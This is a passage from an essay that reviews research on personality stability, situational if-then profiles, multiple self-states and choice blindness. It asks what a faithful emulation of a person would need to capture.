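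The largest recent comparison is *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and all of the Big Five were among the seven that people expected to change least. The researchers then estimated actual changes from eight long-running surveys with 166,971 people in four countries. From 15 to 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. A typical 90-year-old would be less extraverted than about 78% of 15-year-olds. Income, life satisfaction and self-esteem changed by similar or smaller amounts.

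*Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years* (2019), another post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, seems to contradict this. It uses the German household survey, the largest of Wright's eight surveys. But the disagreement is mostly about the length of time. Wright and colleagues' average yearly change, multiplied by 12, comes to about 0.08 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.13 for extraversion, which is easy to overlook or call unimportant. The changes add up over a working life, especially in its early part.

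Average trends also don't describe everyone. Most people become more conscientious as they enter adulthood, but some stay level and others decline. *Are Some People More Consistent* (Wright and Jackson, 2022) correlated each person's answers to all the items in a personality questionnaire with the same person's answers years later, using four surveys with 21,616 people. Most people's profiles of answers were very consistent, partly because most people answer such items alike, so even two strangers' profiles would match to some degree. But some people resembled their earlier selves much less than others did, and those who were consistent between one pair of surveys tended to be consistent between the next pair. How consistent a person is therefore seems to be a lasting trait. Anyone choosing a person to copy would care more about that person's consistency than about the average correlation,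 and could estimate it if the candidate had completed the same questionnaire several times.

### What self-reports can hide

Nearly all these figures come from people describing themselves. Someone who fills in the form at 30 and again at 60 may bring the same self-image and answering habits to it both times. A woman who has always thought of herself as patient may keep ticking "patient" long after her family has stopped agreeing, which would make her look more stable than she is. Funder's textbook points out that we can stop noticing our most characteristic behaviours, and that some traits are easier for other people to see. In the Scottish study, the 77-year-olds' ratings of themselves agreed only moderately with the ratings they received from people close to them.

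Comparing people with their peers can also hide change. Harris and colleagues asked participants to rate themselves against people of roughly their own age. If everyone becomes calmer with age, a person who has become calmer at the usual rate will give the same answer as before.

We also learn little from a questionnaire about why people act as they do. Ruth could give identical answers about her thoroughness at 35 and at 55 even if her reasons for being thorough had changed. Whether her values lasted is a separate question with its own evidence. Funder warns that personality psychology still relies so heavily on questionnaires that it is inviting another critique like Mischel's.

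### Steady people or steady surroundings

Ruth's twenty steady years may be due as much to the hospital as to Ruth herself. Wright and Jackson describe three influences on long-run stability. Chance events, such as running into an old colleague who offers a job, reduce it. Constant factors, such as genes and perhaps formative early experiences, keep it from falling below a certain level. People also choose surroundings that suit them, as when a talkative person goes into sales or a cautious one into auditing, and these choices can make them more consistent over time. In their data, chance had little effect on most people, while a good fit with their surroundings made a sizable number more consistent.

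Estimates of the floor vary widely. R. Chris Fraley and Brent Roberts found that, in samples that began young, correlations fell quickly and then levelled off near 0.25 however long the gap between tests. Replication Index cites a model in which about 70% of the reliable variance is lasting trait. With a reliability of 0.8, this would keep observed correlations above 0.5 indefinitely, but those for the Harvard graduates were far lower. The 70% is probably too high for spans of several decades. The lasting share in such a model also includes the effects of circumstances that stay constant, such as the town or profession of people who never leave it.

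A better test is whether people change when their surroundings do. *Life events and personality change* combines 44 studies with 121,187 participants and finds reliable but fairly small effects. Changes at work, such as a first job, changed personality more than changes in love did. Studies that compare new parents with similar people who have no children find little effect of parenthood on the Big Five. Trait theorists can reasonably count this in their favour, since a personality that stays much the same through a wedding, a baby and a divorce does not depend on any one of them. But people go through these events one at a time and keep most of the rest of their lives, as when a pharmacist divorces but keeps her job at the hospital.

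Personality scores can move quickly when many things in a person's life change together. Anglin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, tested students at three American institutions at the start of an autumn term, and 282 of them again two-thirds of the way through. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness had all fallen, along with wellbeing, social support and healthy habits. Under the maturity principle, the first two should have risen. The falls may reflect a hard few months more than a change in character, and the study had no comparison group outside college. Deliberate change can last longer. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, people's reported gains in emotional stability during a training programme held up a year later, although only 98 people remained in the data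 by then, down from 137 just before the follow-up period.

Nobody has measured how much of adult stability comes from steady surroundings. Twin and family studies find that both genes and environments contribute to stability and to change, but Bleidorn and colleagues say that researchers still know little about which genes or environments are involved. A trait theorist might reply that steady surroundings are partly the person's own doing, since Ruth chose the hospital and decided to stay. This is a good reply for living people but a weaker one for an emulation whose operators choose its work and company, because the copy could have all of Ruth's preferences about where to be and no way to act on them.

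## The interactionist view that what is stable is how a person varies

Interactionists start with how a person's behavior varies between situations, which trait theorists average out. Ruth averages 6.5 open disagreements a month, but that figure doesn't match her rate at work or among her relatives. Averaging loses nothing if the gap between the two settings arose by chance in one month, but if the gap recurs month after month, it is a fact about Ruth that her average leaves out.

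In an example from Mischel, two people are equally aggressive on average, but one bullies people they have power over and is friendly to those who have power over them, while the other does the reverse. If someone planned to copy one of them and give the copy a lot of power, the averages would not show which to choose.

### How one network can produce opposite behaviour

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, set out a model of how such patterns could arise. In their model, personality is a network of mental units of five kinds: the categories a person uses to interpret people and events, beliefs and expectations, feelings, goals and values, and the plans and skills a person can use to act. The network works roughly like this:

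1. The person notices some features of a situation, such as a raised voice, and interprets them in their own way. A feature can also come from inside, such as a low mood or a memory.
2. The interpretation activates some units, inhibits others and leaves the rest alone.
3. The active units excite or inhibit further units, and some feed back and strengthen the ones that set them off.
4. The resulting pattern activates plans, and the person acts.
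5. The action changes the situation, for instance by making somebody angry, and the person now has new features to interpret.

Mischel and Shoda describe a person waiting for the results of medical tests. The person notices something worrying and takes it as a threat to their health. This makes them anxious, so they look for more bad signs and find them. They come to expect the worst and believe that they can do nothing, and defensive habits take over.

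The active units change from minute to minute. The stable part is the wiring, meaning how easily each unit comes to mind and which units excite or inhibit which others. The same wiring produces behaviour that varies regularly with the situation. Suppose one person gets irritated when others seem to ignore her, and another when people tell him personal stories. In an office where nobody chats, she is irritable and he is content, and in a chatty office it is the other way round. Anyone who averaged their moods over both offices might conclude that they were equally irritable.

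The model also changes how we should think about people who seem to contradict themselves. Mischel and Shoda discuss men who are very sensitive to rejection. Such a man may be unusually tender with a new partner, or with one who is about to leave him, and coercive or violent when a settled partner pays attention to somebody else. On this model, his tenderness and his violence are both part of who he is, and the useful question is whether they serve the same goal, such as not being abandoned. Psychologists who believe in self-states would instead explain him as someone who moves between separate bundles of feelings and aims.

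Mischel and Shoda tested the idea by simulating 100 people on a computer, each with a differently connected network, in 15 situations. Each simulated person's pattern of behaviour across the situations was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.66 between runs. The simulated people also differed in their average behaviour, although the program contained no unit for a general tendency. So a lasting difference in averages, which is the main evidence for traits, does not prove that a trait exists as a separate thing in the head. The simulation shows only that such a network could produce the known patterns. The 0.66 depended on how much randomness the researchers put in, so it means little by itself.

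### Six weeks at a summer camp

The best-known evidence about real people comes from another summer camp, more than half a century after Newcomb's. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright worked at a residential treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, especially aggression and poor self-control. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours.

Newcomb had defined situations mostly by place and activity, such as talking at table. Shoda and colleagues wanted to know which differences between situations mattered to the children, so they asked campers and staff to describe other campers and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these conditions came down to whether an encounter was pleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers used these two distinctions to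 choose five situations that could arise in the dining hall or at woodwork: another child teased, provoked or threatened the camper; an adult warned them; an adult excluded them from an activity for a while; another child approached them in a friendly way; or an adult praised them.

For each situation, the researchers measured how often each child showed a behavior, such as verbal aggression, and rescaled the result so that 0 was the average for all the children in that situation. Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, and the rescaling removes that shared difference, leaving only what is particular to the child. The researchers then split each child's observations into two samples and correlated the child's five scores in one with the same five in the other. If a child's scores varied around a general level only by chance, these correlations would average zero.

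| Behaviour | All five situations | Only the three unpleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All the averages in the middle column were reliably above zero. In the last column, those for whining and friendly talk were not.

One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned them, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. This child's profile was very stable (a correlation of 0.89). Another child, whose profile was less stable (0.49), was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way. A counsellor who knew only that both children were aggressive would not have known when to watch each of them closely.

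In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested that people who call themselves consistent on a trait are consistent across situations, and that the low correlations come from everybody else. In their study of college conscientiousness, Mischel and Philip Peake followed 63 students at Carleton College in classrooms, dormitories and the library. The students who called themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest. When Shoda reanalysed the data, however, the if-then profiles of the students who called themselves consistent had an average stability of about 0.5, while those of the other students had almost none.

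Mischel concluded that people who feel consistent are noticing a real regularity, although not the kind psychologists had been looking for. The result also limits his theory, because the researchers could detect no stable profile in many of these students. A candidate could therefore sincerely tell a selection panel "I'm always conscientious", and be right about every setting they have lived in, without being conscientious in a new one.

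### A person as a spread of states

William Fleeson had participants carry a handheld computer for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rated how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they were being at that moment on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychologists call this experience sampling. Each participant's ratings form a distribution that shows how often they acted at each level.

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States*, Fleeson reported that the typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait within two or three weeks. One person's states varied more than different people's averages did, and about as much as moods such as happiness and distress. Yet Fleeson notes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that people's averages in one week typically correlate about 0.9 with their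 averages in another.

These findings are compatible. If two single reports from the same person correlate 0.20 and people report five times a day, a week contains 35 reports, and the averaging formula predicts that weekly averages will correlate 0.90. Larsen found much the same in an earlier study of feelings, *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational Consistency*, based on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in the lives of 42 people. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but averages were highly stable.

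Fleeson also found that the width of a person's distribution is stable, and so is its shape, such as whether it leans to one side. For anyone assessing a candidate, the width may matter as much as the average. Two people might both average 5 for honesty on a seven-point scale, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. An employer who remembered only how they usually behaved would give them the same reference. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the steadier person falls below 3 about once in 30,000 occasions, and the more variable person about once in 44.

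Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed whole trait theory, which treats a trait as the entire distribution rather than a single amount. The theory also includes the processes that move a person from one point in the distribution to another, such as pursuing goals and interpreting events. There is some evidence for this second part, because people whose extraversion varied more also reacted more strongly to situational cues for extraversion. Fleeson thinks situationists were right that traits predict single moments poorly, and trait theorists were right that traits describe long-run averages very well.

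A distribution does not record which situation produced which state, though, and that was the information Mischel cared most about. The person who bullies subordinates and the one who is rude only to superiors could have identical distributions of aggression. We could use the distribution to predict how often each would be aggressive, but we would need the if-then profile to predict when.

### How much of the variation lies between people

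*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 0.18 to 0.33 for the between-person share of the variance in Big Five states. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, a six-day study of more than 900 people, gives a similar range, from 0.16 for extraversion to 0.26 for neuroticism and agreeableness. On these figures, about two-thirds to five-sixths of the variation in how people act comes from the same person acting differently at different times.

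Other studies find that differences between people account for more of the variation. Keller, Yanagida and colleagues (2025), in *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions*, cite shares of 0.29 to 0.46 for personality states. Bauditz and colleagues' own figures ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 in a laboratory study and from 0.48 to 0.58 in daily life. *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs*, an analysis of 222 studies with over a million observations, concludes that the share depends partly on what researchers choose to study and how they measure it. Some of what looks like people changing is also measurement error. Bauditz and colleagues' laboratory questionnaire had only two items for each trait, and the two agreeableness items were rather inconsistent with each other from moment to moment.

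People's average states also do not match their self-descriptions very closely. Keller and colleagues cite correlations of 0.37 to 0.55 between average Big Five states and ordinary trait questionnaires. So a person who scores high on a conscientiousness questionnaire may have a fairly ordinary distribution of conscientious behaviour.

### Epstein and Mischel on the same numbers

With some invented but plausible numbers, we can work out what Epstein and Mischel were each right about. Take some behaviour, remove the general effect of each situation, and set the remaining variance at 1. Suppose it has three sources:

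- **Person, 0.2.** Some people show more of the behaviour than others wherever they are.
- **Person by situation, 0.3.** Each person has their own stable way of departing from their usual level in a given kind of situation, like Ruth going quiet at her father's table.
- **Moment, 0.5.** Everything else that affects a single act, including mood, luck and measurement error.

Two acts by the same person in different situations share only the person's usual level, so they correlate 0.20. Two acts in the same kind of situation also share the person's way of reacting to it, so they correlate 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.

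Next, average k acts in each of two situations. The momentary part shrinks to 0.5/k because it is different every time. The person-by-situation part does not shrink at all, because Ruth is quiet at dinner every time. The correlation between the two averages is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/k)

and as k grows, it approaches 0.2/0.5 = 0.40 and goes no higher. If each of the k acts instead comes from a different situation, both the 0.3 and the 0.5 cancel out. The correlation with another such average then follows Spearman and Brown's formula, with r at 0.20, and approaches 1.

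| Acts in each average | Both averages from the same situation | Averages from two different situations | Every act from a different situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Epstein was right that averaging over enough kinds of occasions reveals lasting differences between people, but Mischel was right that it does not make people consistent from one situation to another. However many times we watch Ruth and her colleagues on the ward and at home, their averages in the two places will never correlate above 0.40, because people have their own stable ways of changing between them. Mischel and Shoda compare a person's average behavior to climate and the changes in it to weather. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler on average than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only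 averages would learn little about why the weather changes.

The arithmetic also shows how much a selection panel could learn by watching somebody. If colleagues have watched a candidate long enough to know exactly how the candidate behaves at work, their knowledge correlates 0.40 with the candidate's average behaviour in a new kind of situation, and only 0.28 with a single act there. Knowing the candidate equally well in five different settings would raise the 0.40 to 0.55. With an unlimited number of settings it would reach 0.63, which still leaves 60% of the differences between people in the new situation unexplained. The panel would do better if the usual level accounted for more of the variance, as in Bauditz and colleagues' daily-life data, or if the new situation resembled one that the panel had already seen.

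### How people read the same situation

Whether a new situation resembles an old one depends on how the person interprets it. Two drivers in the same traffic jam may behave differently because one feels trapped and the other is glad to have an hour to listen to music. Psychologists distinguish between the situations people meet and how they interpret them, but the two are hard to separate in everyday data. A person who reports many stressful moments may have a stressful job or may find ordinary moments stressful.

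Bauditz and colleagues tried to separate them with two studies. In the laboratory study, 186 students at German universities met in small groups on weekly video calls for six weeks, discussing friendly topics in the first three meetings and moral dilemmas in the rest. They repeatedly rated their behavior and how they saw the situation, for example how pleasant it was or how much it called for work. Everyone was in roughly the same situation, so links between the two sets of ratings should come mostly from interpretation. In the daily-life study, 1,596 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland sent in 72,211 such reports from wherever they were.

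The links were similar in the two studies, and their strengths correlated 0.89 across 40 combinations of trait and perception. In both, for instance, people who saw a moment as more positive than usual for them tended to be more extraverted than usual. Bauditz and colleagues conclude that interpretation is the main driver. Circumstances could still reverse a link. People who felt more duty than usual were more conscientious than usual while working but less conscientious while relaxing.

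The links were small, averaging about 0.09 on a scale similar to a correlation's. Participants rated the situation and their own behaviour at the same moment, so a bad mood could have affected both ratings. Bauditz and colleagues mention earlier research in which several such links weakened or vanished once researchers controlled for mood. It is therefore unclear how far people's interpretations cause their behaviour.

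The more important result for the interactionist view is that people differed in these links. Models that gave each person their own link between perception and behaviour fitted better in all 45 cases in the daily-life study and in 28 of 40 in the laboratory. Most of the exceptions concerned threats, deception or romance, which rarely arise on a supervised video call. *Personality states* (2025), a review of recent work, also reports sizeable differences between people in how their states depend on the situation. We would expect these differences if each person has a characteristic if-then profile, and they were found in far larger and more ordinary groups than the campers.

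### Are the profiles weak, or only a description?

One objection is that the profiles are not very stable. The camp averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, and two of the averages for unpleasant situations could have been due to chance. The children were in treatment for behaviour problems, and six weeks is a short time to show that something lasts.

Profiles are noisy when observers see few episodes of each kind, and each child's profile had only five points, but this is only part of the reply. With the invented variances above, two profiles built from five acts per situation would correlate about 0.75, and the best camp average was well below that. Either the observers saw very few episodes in some situations, or the children's individual ways of reacting accounted for less than 0.3 of the variance. If that share is 0.15 and the person's share is still 0.2, the ceiling on consistency between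 two situations rises from 0.40 to 0.57, which would suit trait theorists better. The daily-life studies help to show that profiles exist, but not how long they last. Bauditz and colleagues surveyed people in five waves about five months apart, but estimated one set of links per person for the whole period, so we can't see whether anyone's links changed.

Critics can also say that a profile only restates the data, much as Funder complained that narrow traits explain little. Mischel and Shoda's best answer is their choice of situations. A child can be teased by another child anywhere, so a profile based on responses to teasing makes testable predictions about places where nobody has watched the child. The camp data also tested whether profiles were stable, since their stability would have averaged zero if variation around a child's usual level were only noise.

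Researchers have also turned single if-then links into measures for comparing people. *Dynamic Personality Science* describes one called task-contingent conscientiousness, which is how much more conscientious a person becomes when a task gets harder. Someone who scores high may be lazy on quiet days and excellent in a crisis. The score is relatively stable, like a trait, although it measures a change within the person.

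The objection is stronger against the network itself. Nobody has mapped the connections in one person's network, and a network with enough units and connections could fit almost any behaviour after the fact. Mischel later called the model a "meta-theory", meant to help researchers ask good questions about particular people and problems. There is moderate evidence that profiles are stable, but the evidence that a network of this kind produces them is indirect.

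### What would count as a core

If the interactionists are right, a person's core is the set of links between what they notice, what they take it to mean, what they want and what they do. Those links would produce both Ruth's average outspokenness and her silence at dinner. If she moved somewhere that set off different links, her behaviour could change completely while her core stayed the same. A faithful copy of her would inherit all the links, including any that nothing in her life had set off.

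Mischel and Shoda expect the wiring to stay the same unless the person learns something new, develops or undergoes a biochemical change. Those are large exceptions for an emulation. One that can learn will keep changing its wiring, and one built without hormones, as Eon Systems' fly largely was, would start with a biochemical change.

A profile can also be evidence about motives, which an average seldom is. A wish not to hurt people could explain both Ruth's loud telephone calls and her quiet dinners. So could a fear of getting into trouble, since she would be blamed for a patient's death and would start a row by contradicting her father. The two motives would lead to different behaviour if Ruth found an error that could harm a patient but that nobody could trace to her. Each new kind of situation we see her in rules out some of the motives that fitted the others, so we might learn more about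 what she wants from one bad week somewhere else than from twenty years on the same ward.

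## The view that one person holds several selves

Interactionists explain Ruth's opposite behaviour on the ward and at home by one set of links that responds to different situations. Theorists of several selves think she moves from one self-state to another. They would say that at her father's table she wants peace more than accuracy, old quarrels come easily to mind, and she thinks of herself as the difficult daughter. On the ward she has other aims and another idea of who she is. They think healthy people have a repertoire of such states.

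The case for this view begins with a limit on memory. Ruth knows far too much about herself to think of it all at once, so only part of it can guide her at any moment. Which part depends on where she is and who is with her. The same people and places keep bringing up the same memories, feelings and goals, so these become linked and return as a set. Over the years she acquires several sets, some with different goals from others. She feels like one person throughout, but she may be a poor judge of that, since people in some experiments have defended choices they never made.

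### Selves made of self-knowledge

The version of this view that is easiest to test comes from social psychology. In 1987 Hazel Markus and Elissa Wurf described the working self-concept, the part of a person's self-knowledge that is in mind at a given moment. Chen (2024) explains in *The Working Self-Concept and Authenticity* that the self-knowledge stored in long-term memory is fairly stable, which gives people a sense of continuity. But the part in mind changes with the situation. A classroom, for example, brings someone's knowledge of themselves as a student into working memory, and their thoughts, feelings and behaviour shift to match. Chen also studies the selves people have with particular relatives, friends and partners. Even when the other person is absent, shopping for a present for them or meeting a stranger with the same laugh can call up the matching self.

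In 1986 Markus and Ziva Kunda made some women feel very similar to other people and others feel very unusual. The two groups then described themselves in similar general terms, but they differed in how quickly they judged whether words about similarity and uniqueness applied to them. The experiment changed what came easily to mind but left the women's general self-descriptions about the same, so it fell far short of changing their selves.

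Allen McConnell's multiple self-aspects framework (2011) treats the self as a network of self-aspects, such as "pharmacist", "daughter" and "me when I'm tired", each linked to a set of attributes. A cue that activates one self-aspect makes its attributes easier to bring to mind, and makes attributes that belong only to the others harder to recall. Suppose Ruth sees herself as careful and outspoken as a pharmacist, and as careful and quiet as a daughter. If a colleague calls her careless, she should feel worse about herself as a daughter too, because "careful" belongs to both self-aspects. If the colleague calls her timid, her view of herself as a daughter should hardly change. McConnell and colleagues have found that feedback on one self-aspect affects another more when the two share more attributes.

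*Lives as Collections of Strands* extends the idea from moments to whole lives. A strand is a long-running part of a life, such as Ruth's job, with its own role, people, setting, norms and habits. A self-aspect is a cross-section of a strand at one moment. A copy of Ruth would remember her job but would have none of the people in it.

### Selves that therapists describe

Therapists often use "self" in a stronger sense, for a state that takes over and has wishes of its own. Jeffrey Young, who developed schema therapy for personality disorders, called such states schema modes. On this theory, childhood neglect or abuse leaves people with lasting expectations, for instance that others will abandon them. When something triggers the expectation, a person may give in to it, avoid it or act as if the opposite were true, and these responses lead to different modes. In the Vulnerable Child mode people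 feel small and overwhelmed, and in the Detached Protector mode they go numb. Another mode is the Healthy Adult. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) describes a version of the model in which everybody has modes, and people with severe problems shift between them more often or more abruptly, or get stuck in one. On this view, dissociative identity disorder is an extreme form of something everybody has.

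Researchers can measure modes in healthy people. According to *Music students' psychological profiles*, the developers of a 14-mode questionnaire tried it on 319 people without a disorder as well as on patients. But scoring someone on 14 modes doesn't show that they have 14 selves, just as scoring them on the Big Five traits doesn't show that they have five. To show that people switch between modes, researchers have to trigger one, and Krans, Hilgefort and Lobbestael (2026), in *Experimental Research on Schema Modes*, found only five published experiments in which researchers had tried to do so.

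In a 2005 experiment, 18 healthy people and 36 patients with personality disorders watched ten minutes of film scenes of child abuse, and a neutral clip a week before or after. Across the groups, the abuse scenes raised scores for the Abandoned or Abused Child, Punishing Parent and Detached Protector modes. In 2010, researchers showed 20 minutes of the same film to a new sample that included 35 healthy people, and unhealthy modes rose significantly only in patients with borderline personality disorder. Anyone might feel sad or numb after such scenes, so even the 2005 result may only show a change of mood.

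Krans and colleagues also describe a study of 20 patients in drama, art and movement therapy. Therapists who rated the recordings saw the Vulnerable Child mode increase, both in sessions designed to bring it out and in ordinary ones. The patients' own ratings showed no significant change in either kind of session. The therapists may have noticed a change that the patients missed, or may have seen one because their theory led them to expect it.

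The same doubt applies to the work of the psychoanalyst Philip Bromberg, which rests largely on sessions with patients. In *Standing in the Spaces* (1996), Bromberg described health as "the capacity to feel like one self while being many". In this account, children start out with separate states, and attentive parents help them move between these states so smoothly that they feel continuous. Adults switch when staying in the current state would bring too much shame or fear. If a patient chats warmly and then turns cold when the analyst mentions a holiday, Bromberg might conclude that the patient had switched to another self-state, one with its own memories of people leaving. Bromberg thought that everyone dissociates a little in this way, and that it becomes an illness only when a person can't hold two states in mind together.

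Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, began to develop Internal Family Systems therapy in the 1980s, after patients with eating disorders kept describing inner parts that quarrelled like relatives. He sorted the parts by role. "Exiles" carry old pain, "managers" keep life under control so that nothing triggers the pain, and "firefighters" suppress it when it surfaces, for example by bingeing. When a part "blends" with a person, it takes over, and the person sees everything as it does until they manage to step back. Internal Family Systems is one of the best-known theories of inner multiplicity, but Schwartz also thinks that everyone has a single core beneath the parts, an undamaged Self that is calm, curious and compassionate.

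In a 2013 trial, Nancy Shadick and colleagues gave this therapy to 39 people with rheumatoid arthritis and an education programme to 40 others. The therapy group reported greater improvements in pain and physical function. That is some evidence that the therapy helps, but it doesn't show that people have several selves, because talking to an angry "part" might also help someone who has one self and only imagines the part.

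### Selves that follow one another in time

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, divides people by time. This theory starts from how quickly a reward loses value when we have to wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward worth A now is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

if it arrives after a delay of D, where k measures impatience. Suppose Ruth wants to watch a late film on Thursday, which would be worth 60 to her that evening. Being well rested on Friday would be worth 100, but it comes a day later. With k set at 1 per day, her preferences run as follows:

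| Days until Thursday evening | Value of the film | Value of being rested |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 |

From Monday to Wednesday, Ruth intends to go to bed early on Thursday instead of staying up for a film. Half a day before the film, she values it and being rested equally, and on Thursday evening she stays up. On Friday she regrets it. If rewards instead lost a fixed 20% of their value for each day of delay, she would value being rested a third more than the film every day, so she would never change her mind.

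Ainslie treats Monday's Ruth and Thursday's Ruth as successive selves with partly opposed interests. Monday's Ruth can try to limit what Thursday's Ruth can do, for instance by lending someone the television. They can also bargain. If Thursday's Ruth gives in, she has reason to expect that she will give in on later evenings too, so she is in effect choosing for a whole series. Suppose she has the same choice on four evenings in a row. The four rows of the table show the choices as she sees them on the first evening. The totals are 125 for the films and 128 for rest, so she goes to bed. With only three evenings at stake, the films would have the higher total, 110 to 108. On Ainslie's account, willpower consists largely of such bargains, so one lapse can do a lot of damage by removing the person's reason to expect that later selves will cooperate.

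People do reverse their preferences in this way. In 1995 Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein offered 36 people choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one, and 34 of them switched to the smaller one as both rewards drew closer. But a single formula, with the same k and the same likings throughout, produces both of Ruth's preferences. Her successive selves differ only in how near they are to the film, so there is no need to assume more than one self. The formula also shows that a person with fixed values can still break a sincere promise when temptation is close.

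### Lifton's doctors

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the idea of a second self to explain mass murder. For *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), he interviewed 29 men who had taken part in Nazi medicine, nearly all of them doctors, and 80 former Auschwitz prisoners who had worked on the medical blocks. Camp doctors chose which arrivals would go straight to the gas chambers, yet by many accounts they were affectionate husbands and fathers when they went home on leave. Lifton called the mechanism "doubling" and defined it as "the division of the self into two functioning wholes". A doctor formed an "Auschwitz self" that could do the killing, and kept a prior self that let him still think of himself as a healer and a decent man. The Auschwitz self existed partly to protect the prior self from guilt, and each knew what the other did. Lifton thought the process was largely unconscious but still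 held the doctors responsible for it.

One objection is that many of these men had no conflict to escape. Historians of Nazi medicine, such as Robert Proctor and Michael Kater, have shown how willingly German doctors took up racial ideas, and about 45% of them joined the Nazi party. Lifton's own book includes the camp doctor Fritz Klein, who told a prisoner that as a doctor he wanted to preserve life, and so would cut a gangrenous appendix out of a body. He said the Jews were the gangrenous appendix of mankind. A single self with monstrous beliefs is enough to explain Klein. The psychologist James Waller, in *Becoming Evil* (2002), argues that killing changes the only self a perpetrator has, and that a theory of divided selves obscures this.

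The interviews are also weak evidence, because they took place more than thirty years later and a man who had worked in a camp had a strong motive to say that he had felt like a different person there. Lifton's account may still fit doctors who drank heavily through their first selections and then adjusted. But a man can behave differently at work and at home, and avoid thinking about one while at the other, without having two selves.

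### Why feeling like one self proves little

People's reports about what they want, and why, are sometimes wrong, which weakens the objection most people would make to these theorists, that they feel like one person. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once on 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even by a generous count. Independent raters found their explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for genuine choices, and some people praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues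 call this choice blindness.

Choice blindness also occurs with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate statements on a questionnaire, then used a hidden layer of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements. When discussing their answers, 69% accepted at least one opinion opposite to the one they had given minutes before. People with extreme ratings noticed more of the reversals, but about 31% of the changes to the most extreme answers still went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral views noticed no more reversals than the rest.

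Newer work suggests that many of these people noticed the swaps but didn't say so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs and were shown the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time but correctly picked out 84% afterwards. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, was closer to the original design and gives less support to this explanation. People picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, but they also forgot nearly half of those they had reported, so it is hard to say how many they had noticed.

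Trust in the experimenter also affects how often people object to a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer crash partway through the task and sent in an actor to fix it. On the next swapped face, 44% of people objected if the actor had seemed incompetent and 11% if he had seemed competent. By the last swap the gap had shrunk and was no longer reliable. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, defend the original interpretation. They argue that participants in earlier experiments changed their preferences afterward, which people who were merely being polite would not do. In their own study, 80 people accepted 77% of ordinary swaps, but the shift in later preferences after those swaps was too small to distinguish from chance.

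So people probably know their choices better than the first experiments suggested, but that doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy. Eight of the ten who never objected said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen, and if they had noticed the swaps, they were knowingly making those reasons up. An interviewer who asked "why did you do that?" of someone being considered for emulation could get a fluent, false answer whether or not the person knew it was false. This doesn't show that the person has several selves, because someone with one core could also misreport it.

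Split-brain patients seem to offer more direct evidence. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the classic experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, a word appeared on the patient's left, where only the right half of the brain could see it. Patients would say they had seen nothing, while their left hand picked out the object the word named. One patient's left hemisphere, which controlled speech, saw a chicken claw while the right saw a snow scene. His left hand pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *An information integration theory of consciousness* states the usual conclusion, that each hemisphere has its own private experience. If so, one body can have two streams of experience even though the person who speaks feels like a single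 self.

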